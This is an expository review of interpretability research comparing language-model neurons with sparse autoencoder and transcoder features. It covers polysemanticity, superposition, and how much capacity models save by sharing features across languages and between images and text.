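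Even a neuron's strongest activations may have several different meanings. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, used language models to list everything that seemed to activate a neuron strongly, split the list into simple conditions and group those by meaning. Neurons averaged 4.5 to 5.5 groups in Llama 3.1 8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. These counts may be too high, because the first step deliberately keeps every plausible explanation. Liu and colleagues also didn't run the procedure on dictionary features, which might have several groups as well.

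In the third test, a classifier used a single unit (a neuron or a feature) to recognise a concept such as a sentiment or a type of code. Neurons scored at least as well as features in all eight models, by margins of 0.01 to 0.07 in the area under the ROC curve. This is weak evidence that a neuron means one thing, because a unit can separate two sets of examples while mainly responding to something else. The word-pair test shows this. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 common pairs, such as "social security", and found the best single unit for each in the first six layers. Classifiers built on neurons recognised the pairs very well, but the text that most strongly activated the chosen neuron almost never contained the pair.

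The features' advantage on word pairs also depends on the dictionary. The 75.6 per cent figure is for Google's transcoders. In Qwen 3 4B, a Matryoshka transcoder reached 21.7 per cent and an ordinary top-k transcoder 2.6 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent for neurons. The test covers early layers, where matches are usually less common, so it does not measure what features add in later layers.

The replacement test calls for similar caution. Keeping only the strongest neurons changed the model's predictions a lot. The researchers then trained a linear correction to the output, partly to keep the predictions close to the original model's, after which the neurons did better than the transcoders. They don't describe a matching correction for the transcoders, so some of the neurons' advantage may come from the extra training. The neurons' reconstruction error was still larger than the transcoders',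 which suggests that some of what transcoders reconstruct has little effect on the next token, though it might matter for predictions the test did not include.

### Overlap between concepts

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared Gemma 2 2B's own units with SAE features by measuring how many responded to several concepts, such as parts of speech or types of news article. For each concept they took the 80 units with the highest average activation, and calculated what percentage of the selected units appeared in every concept's list. For parts of speech, the overlap was about 38 per cent for the model's own units and 18 per cent for an SAE with 16,000 features. An SAE with 65,000 features had less overlap in all five datasets. Dictionary features were less mixed, but a substantial number still responded strongly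 to every part of speech.

The units they call neurons are coordinates of the model's hidden state, not MLP neurons. A few of these coordinates have unusually large values and could appear in every concept's top 80 whatever the text is about.

A second measure compares the full distributions of a unit's activations for different concepts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. On a dataset with 14 categories, the average rose from 0.405 for the coordinates to 0.621 and 0.680 for the two SAEs. Some of this gain follows automatically from sparsity, because a unit that is active for only one concept scores 1 even if it is rarely active, and sparse features are more likely to be active for only one concept.

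The interventions are more convincing. Fereidouni and colleagues tried to remove one concept while leaving the others alone, by reducing each activation according to how likely it was to come from the target concept. This worked better on SAE features than on coordinates in 38 of 40 comparisons. When they set the units to zero instead, features did better in only 19.

### Why Sonnet's features did not look like neurons

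Much of the apparent contradiction between the results for Claude 3 Sonnet and for open models comes from how features were counted. In Sonnet, 82 per cent of a sample of features had no neuron in earlier layers with a correlation above 0.3. That figure counts each sampled feature once, while "over half" counts a feature each time it is active. When each feature is counted once, 93 per cent of the features in the second half of Gemma 3 4B have no matching neuron. Ye and colleagues compared only output directions for a transcoder in the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and got a similar result, in which 3.2 per cent of its features had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with some neuron and 66 per cent had no similarity above 0.3 with any neuron.

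Sonnet's dictionary was also trained on the residual stream halfway through the model, where a feature may draw on many neurons in several layers. A transcoder imitates a single MLP, so it is more likely to copy that MLP's neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not study residual stream SAEs. When they trained SAEs on an MLP's output, matched features accounted for only about 19 per cent of activity, even with a threshold of 0.5.

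Correlation can also miss a neuron whose weights match a feature. Suppose a neuron's activation is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, plus 9 on the one token in a thousand where the feature is active. The activation shows very clearly when the feature is active, but their correlation is only 0.27, because most of the neuron's variance comes from the other 999 tokens. Discarding weak activations would reveal the match. This probably explains only some of the 82 per cent, since Templeton and colleagues also inspected pairs by hand and saw almost no resemblance.

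### Translations and images

None of these comparisons tested at scale whether matched features are shared across languages or between text and images. Arora and colleagues came closest. They found a neuron for "hot" using antonym prompts in nine languages, but did not match neurons to dictionary features. The main experiments by Ye, Fereidouni and Liu and their colleagues used neither translated text nor images. Shabalin and Piotrowski used mostly English text and no images.

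The researchers examined one prompt that asks Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red". Three neurons in layer 22 were active on the Russian word. One also responds to "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to tokens that look or sound like "red", such as "ted". In one of the researchers' own transcoders, two features in the circuit had only the English word "red" among their strongest examples. The directions of these features were approximately mixtures of neuron directions. For one feature, a combination of four neurons gave a cosine similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the closest neuron alone. Google's transcoder had no such feature, and its closest equivalent responded to both "red" and "transparent", like the neuron it matched.

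In this example, the neurons respond across languages, and the features separate meanings more cleanly. This is a single prompt, and because the answer is the English word "red", the features might partly represent the upcoming output.

If a feature is active on the same concept in English and Turkish, and a neuron reliably predicts when that feature is active in both languages, then the neuron is shared too, at least when it is strongly active. The contrast between shared features and unshared neurons therefore can't hold for such features. But matches are most common in later layers, where the studies of Haiku and of the models trained on five languages found more language-specific features. The matched features might mostly mark text in a particular language, such as French or Arabic, and the shared features in the middle layers might combine several neurons. Researchers could check this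 by selecting features that pass a translation test and comparing the fraction that match a neuron with the fraction among unshared features that are equally active in the same layer. Gemma 3 also accepts images, so the same check would work for photographs and captions.

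## Superposition across languages and modalities, and what sharing saves

Researchers usually explain why features look cleaner than neurons with the superposition hypothesis, as Sawant and Krejčí do in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026). The hypothesis predicts polysemantic neurons, but researchers who study language models and CLIP have to argue in the other direction, from the units they observe to the hidden structure. Written out, the inference has three steps:

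1. Neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated contents.
2. A sparse dictionary finds directions that respond to one concept each.
3. Therefore the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, along overlapping directions.

The evidence for the first two steps is fairly good, although the contrast is smaller than it seemed because some features in Gemma 3 match single neurons. But the conclusion is about the number of concepts and the angles between their directions, which the first two steps don't measure.

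Zhang and colleagues also question the first step. They treat a concept as the set of inputs it applies to, so the inputs that activate any neuron form a concept. A neuron is then polysemantic only relative to the concepts people have words for. It is hard to think of a pattern common to Korean text, citations, dialogue and web requests, but that is weak evidence that none exists.

### Directions that miss the neurons

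Polysemantic neurons and clean SAE features don't by themselves show that a layer uses superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons, which can take negative values as Llama's can, and represents two concepts. Korean text produces the activations (0.71, 0.71) and a web request produces (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both inputs, and an SAE trained on these activations could learn one clean feature for each. But the two directions are orthogonal, and two concepts in two dimensions don't need superposition. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, makes the same point that neurons can be polysemantic even when features don't outnumber them, because the features don't line up with the neurons.

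A layer like this can hold only as many concepts as it has neurons, so finding more concepts than neurons would rule it out. The main dictionary for the one-layer model had about seven features per neuron, but dictionary size is a poor measure of the number of concepts because larger dictionaries split features. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, the researchers who released Google's Gemma Scope dictionaries warned that 30 million dictionary features would not show that the model itself has 30 million features.

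A stricter count includes only features that reappear after retraining. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. Only 30 per cent of the features, about 39,000, were shared across seeds. Llama's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so even this reduced count is nearly ten times the number of features that could have mutually orthogonal directions. Paulo and Belrose still advise against treating an SAE's features as a complete list of those the model uses.

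Counting recurring features can also overstate the number of concepts when a concept varies continuously. The same survey describes work by Engels and colleagues, who found that language models represent months as points around a circle in a two-dimensional subspace. An SAE could cover that circle with twelve narrow features, although the model may have a single two-dimensional representation.

### Neurons that share by accident

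Neurons can also become polysemantic when they outnumber the concepts a network represents. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes a result by Lecomte and colleagues, who showed mathematically that random initialisation can assign several concepts to one neuron even in this case. Regularisation or noise during training can then keep the concepts there. For example, if 100 concepts are each assigned at random to one of 1,000 neurons, we should expect about five pairs to share a neuron (4,950 possible pairs divided by 1,000), while about 900 neurons have no concept.

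Retraining could help show whether contents share a neuron by chance or because of superposition. If the sharing is due to chance, a second model trained from a different seed should mix different contents. Superposition should instead produce a pattern in the pairings, because the concepts that shared dimensions in the small networks of Elhage and colleagues were those that rarely appeared together. Bricken and colleagues trained a second one-layer transformer, which could be used to check whether Korean text again shares neurons with web requests.

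### Clean features in untrained networks

The second step also has a problem, because SAEs find describable features even in networks that have learned nothing, such as the one-layer model with shuffled weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compares SAEs trained on Pythia, a series of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with SAEs trained on copies that have random weights but the same average and spread in each weight matrix. The researchers scored automated descriptions of 100 features from each SAE.

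In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where every occurrence of a token received a new random vector. But features in the random networks mostly responded to one token or a few at every depth, while features in the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers.

One possible reason is that the input is already in superposition. A model has tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary but only a few thousand dimensions, and each position holds one token. The starting vectors therefore use more directions than there are dimensions, but only sparsely, and a random network may preserve this structure. The researchers offer this as one hypothesis and leave the cause to later work. If they are right, a large dictionary of clean features can come from superposition of tokens alone, without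 any learned concepts.

Features that respond across languages are better evidence of learning, because nothing in a fully random network would make its vectors for the Greek and Korean names of a bridge similar. The exceptions are text that looks the same in both languages, such as commas and numerals, and randomized networks that keep their trained token embeddings, which might already place translations close together.

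The survey reports that Gurnee and colleagues (2023) found early-layer neurons in trained Pythia models that respond to both a compound word and unrelated phrases. The sum of three such neurons distinguished one compound almost perfectly from the other word combinations observed. The researchers took this as evidence of superposition, but did not try to show that the model has more features than neurons. The survey concludes that nobody has measured how much superposition, rotation and accident each contribute to polysemantic neurons in a trained model. Superposition is probably still common, given how many features recur.

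### Why concepts that rarely meet can share neurons

Superposition requires a way to tell apart concepts that share neurons. Suppose four neurons represent six concepts, and each concept activates a different pair of neurons at strength 1.

| Concept | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Korean text | 1 and 2 |
| Web requests | 1 and 3 |
| Citations | 1 and 4 |
| Recipes | 2 and 3 |
| Poems | 2 and 4 |
| Legal terms | 3 and 4 |

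Each neuron responds to three unrelated concepts. To score a concept, a later layer adds the activations of its two neurons, subtracts 1, and sets negative results to zero. On Korean text, the score for Korean is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and every other score is 0. On a Korean web request, the four neurons have activations of 2, 1, 1 and 0. Korean and web requests each score 2, but citations and recipes each score 1 although neither is present.

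Elhage and colleagues trained small networks that face this trade-off. When concept $i$ appears alone at strength 1, the loss terms in their model, added up over $i$, are

$$\sum_i I_i\left(1-\text{ReLU}(\lVert W_i\rVert^2+b_i)\right)^2+\sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,\text{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i+b_j)^2$$

where $W_i$ is the concept's direction, $I_i$ its importance and $b_i$ a constant that the network adds when reading it. The first sum is the cost of failing to detect a concept that is present, and the second is the cost of detecting one that isn't. In the four-neuron example, $\lVert W_i\rVert^2$ is 2, $W_j \cdot W_i$ is 1 or 0, and every $b$ is −1, so both sums are zero. All the remaining cost comes from inputs that contain two or more concepts.

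Two independent concepts that each appear on 1 token in 1,000 appear together on one in a million. In the survey's simplest case, a network with a single dimension stores two concepts as +1 and −1, which cancel when both are present, so neither is detected. This error doesn't occur for concepts that never appear together. At the frequencies above, sharing the dimension misses two occurrences per million tokens on average, while storing only one concept misses about 1,000. Sharing gives the lower error as long as each concept appears on less than half of the tokens.

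Which concepts appear together also affects the directions a network gives them. Elhage and colleagues found that a network gave orthogonal directions to concepts that always appeared together if there was room. With less room it placed the directions side by side, and with even less it merged them into one. It usually gave opposite directions to concepts that never appeared together.

Features for Korean text and web requests can overlap with little interference because few tokens belong to both, although a Korean page can contain a web address. Features for Korean and citations would interfere more, since Korean academic papers contain both. Features for concepts in a single language can generally overlap with little interference. For example, "bridge" in Korean and "tax" in Finnish almost never occur on the same token, so their features can overlap heavily. But a feature that marks Korean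 text is active along with every concept that appears in Korean, so its direction should overlap very little with theirs.

Image and text features also rarely interfere with each other, because each input to CLIP is either an image or text, and so is each input position in a vision-language assistant. Interference becomes possible in the assistant's deeper layers, after attention has moved information from image patches to words. Because interference is otherwise rare, a single unit could respond to both photographs of harbours and text about tax, and its activity in both modalities would not indicate a common concept. For the same reason, keeping separate image and text directions for baseball would cause little interference in CLIP.

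### Five million features or a hundred thousand

Suppose a model has to represent 100,000 concepts in 50 languages. With a separate feature for every concept in every language, it needs 5 million features. With one feature per concept and one per language, it needs 100,050, and it represents "bridge" in Korean by activating the bridge feature and the Korean feature together.

*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), an informal note, distinguishes composition from superposition. In the shared scheme, the model composes each combination from two parts. In the separate scheme, each combination has its own direction, and the model must use superposition to fit them all in. According to Anthropic's summary, the two differ in how they generalise and in what a linear map can compute from them. For example, a composed scheme can represent a concept in Korean after learning it only in English.

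Shared features are active more often, so their overlaps cause interference more often. Assume the languages are equally common and each concept appears on 1 token in 1,000 in every language.

| | Shared features | One feature per language |
|---|---|---|
| A concept's feature is active on | 1 token in 1,000 | 1 token in 50,000 |
| Two concepts collide, same language | 1 token in 1 million | 1 token in 50 million |
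| Two concepts collide, different languages | Not applicable | Never |

An overlap between two shared features therefore causes errors 50 times as often as the same overlap between two Korean features. In Elhage and colleagues' experiments, a concept that appeared more often than the others pushed their directions away from its own. When one of the five concepts in their two-dimensional network became about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the network stopped representing it. A shared feature helps in all 50 languages, but a Korean-only feature is 50 times rarer, so a small model might drop it.

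Sharing features across languages barely changes how many are active at once. If there are 100,000 concepts and each occurs on 1 in 1,000 tokens, an average token activates 100 concept features with or without sharing, and sharing adds one for the language. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proves a related trade-off, in which a dictionary with one feature fewer than the true one must use at least twice as many active features on some input. The theorem assumes that every combination of features occurs, which isn't true of languages, so sharing can save far more features with a much smaller increase in active ones.

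### Bounds on storing and computing

The saving in features looks large if each feature needs its own share of a layer. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) gives each feature a capacity between 0 and 1, roughly the fraction of a dimension it has to itself, and shows that the total cannot exceed the number of dimensions. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, 5 million features would average at most 0.0008 of a dimension each, and 100,050 would average at most 0.04. But capacity measures only the geometry of the directions, which doesn't determine how accurately a later layer can read a feature.

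Theory predicts a much smaller saving in storage. Among 100,050 directions of equal length in 4,096 dimensions, at least one pair must have an absolute cosine similarity of 0.0153 or more. With 5 million directions, this lower bound rises only to 0.0156. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that a layer can hold exponentially many features relative to its number of neurons, even if they must be read back with a linear map.

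Computing new features takes far more resources than storing them. Adler and Shavit's *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) proves that, for a broad class of problems, computing $n$ features takes at least on the order of $\sqrt{n \log n}$ neurons and $n \log n$ parameters. The table applies these bounds and the survey's storage bounds to the two schemes, with $k$ active features per token (100 or 101). It leaves out constant factors, so only the ratios in the last column are meaningful.

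| Task | Grows as | Separate | Shared | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store, with the best sparse decoder | $k \ln(n/k)$ | 1,080 | 700 | 1.6 |
| Store, with one fixed linear map | $k^2 \ln n$ | 154,000 | 117,000 | 1.3 |
| Compute, neurons | $\sqrt{n \ln n}$ | 8,800 | 1,070 | 8 |
| Compute, parameters | $n \ln n$ | 77 million | 1.2 million | 67 |

Using one-fiftieth as many features reduces the dimensions needed for storage by only about a quarter to a third, but it could remove nearly all of the parameters needed for computation. If a model has learned that a certain bridge is in San Francisco, it can store the connection once instead of 50 times. Each language still needs its own words, so the saving applies mainly in the middle layers. This fits the results for Haiku and for the models trained on five languages, which shared features most widely in those layers.

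The factor of 67 is probably too high. According to the survey, the lower bound applies to a single architecture that can compute every member of a family of functions, and one specialised function may need far less. Fifty copies of the same fact are also highly regular, so they may be easier to compute than 50 unrelated facts.

A model with shared features can also recover combinations of them. "Bridge in Korean" is true when "bridge" and "Korean" are both true, and the survey describes a construction by Hänni and colleagues that makes every such pair readable from one layer. With inputs in superposition, the required width grows roughly as the square root of the number of input features, although the omitted logarithmic factors can be enormous and the proof doesn't show that training would find the construction. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares Hänni and colleagues' method,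 which can emulate a circuit of width about $d^{1.5}$ in a network of width $d$, with Adler and Shavit's, which reaches a capacity close to $d^2$. For a width of 4,096, again without constants, $d^{1.5}$ is about 260,000 and Adler and Shavit's upper limit, $d^2/\ln d$, is about 2 million. Both figures are large enough for the shared scheme but too small for the separate one.

Small networks can learn to compute this way, but they don't always do so. In one experiment that the survey describes, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained a network with 50 neurons to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 inputs. When trained on the usual squared error, the network handled half the inputs and ignored the rest. When trained on the fourth power of the error, it used 5 to 7 neurons for each input, and each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs, much like the four-neuron example. Large language models are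 harder to assess. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) points out that a layer much narrower than its number of features is consistent with several mechanisms, so the count alone can't show that the layer computes in superposition.

### Do languages compete for room?

If models shared every concept perfectly, adding a language would take little room beyond its vocabulary and grammar. But a model of fixed size often gets worse as researchers add languages. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) calls this the curse of multilinguality and attributes it to competition for parameters, which harms the languages with the most data. Languages with little data gain from the others, especially similar ones.

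*The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) tested whether the amount of training data explains the decline. With 12 languages, performance fell by about 40 per cent when the data grew with each added language, and by about 52 per cent when the total stayed fixed. On average, a language did best when the model covered only two or three languages. The researchers rule out data volume, but they can't tell whether the cause is fewer parameters per language, less training on each, or interference between the languages' representations.

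*Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* (2026) compared how well multilingual and monolingual models identify the intended sense of a word in English and Spanish. The multilingual models did worse. Their vectors were also less evenly spread over the available directions, and they split more words into several tokens. These differences and a measure of attention together accounted for the penalty better than whether a model was multilingual. The evidence is correlational, but it suggests that tokenisation and crowding of the vectors both contribute.

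None of these experiments measured sharing, so they don't show whether it frees capacity. If anything, the comparison by Lindsey and colleagues suggests that it doesn't. If models shared features because they lacked room, the smaller model should have shared more, but Haiku, the larger one, did. A larger model may share more because it is better at recognising that two sentences mean the same thing. Researchers could test this directly by training models of several sizes on English alone and on English plus other languages, with the same amount of English text. They would then measure how much the added languages reduce performance in English, and whether the loss is smaller in models with more shared features.

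### What partial sharing does to the saving

Real models probably fall between the two schemes. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) traced subject–verb agreement in 29 languages and five model families, and found partly shared circuits. Overlap was greatest between languages that mark agreement on the verb. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) likewise found that syntactic mechanisms transfer better between similar languages, and that the amount of training data has little effect.

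Partial sharing can remove much of the saving. If 90 per cent of concepts are fully shared and the rest have a separate feature in each language, the model needs 90,000 + 10,000 × 50 + 50 = 590,050 features. That is 8.5 times fewer than the 5 million needed without sharing, compared with 50 times fewer under full sharing.

The effect of related but different directions is harder to calculate. Suppose a concept's directions in $L$ languages all have the same cosine similarity $\rho$ with one another. The best single direction captures a fraction

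$$\frac{1+(L-1)\rho}{L}$$

of each one's squared length. At the 0.58 that Lee and colleagues measured between CLIP's image and text directions for baseball, one direction captures 79 per cent for two languages and 59 per cent for 50. If the model needs the remaining 41 per cent, it has to represent a correction for each language, and the cost depends on how many different corrections there are.

| Corrections added to the shared features | Features needed |
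|---|---|
| One for each language, the same for every concept | 100,050 |
| One for each concept in each of ten language groups | 1,100,050 |
| One for each concept in each language | 5,100,000 |

All three rows are compatible with the same cosine similarity. In the first row, the correction is just the language feature, and the saving is complete. In the last row, the model needs slightly more features than it would without sharing, though later layers can still use the common part for computations that don't depend on the language. The results on similar languages suggest a case closer to the middle row, at least for grammar.

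Sharing features between images and text could save at most half of them. Representing 100,000 concepts takes 200,000 features if each modality has its own set, or 100,002 if the two share one feature per concept and add one feature per modality. How much CLIP could save depends on whether its image and text directions differ by the same offset for every concept.
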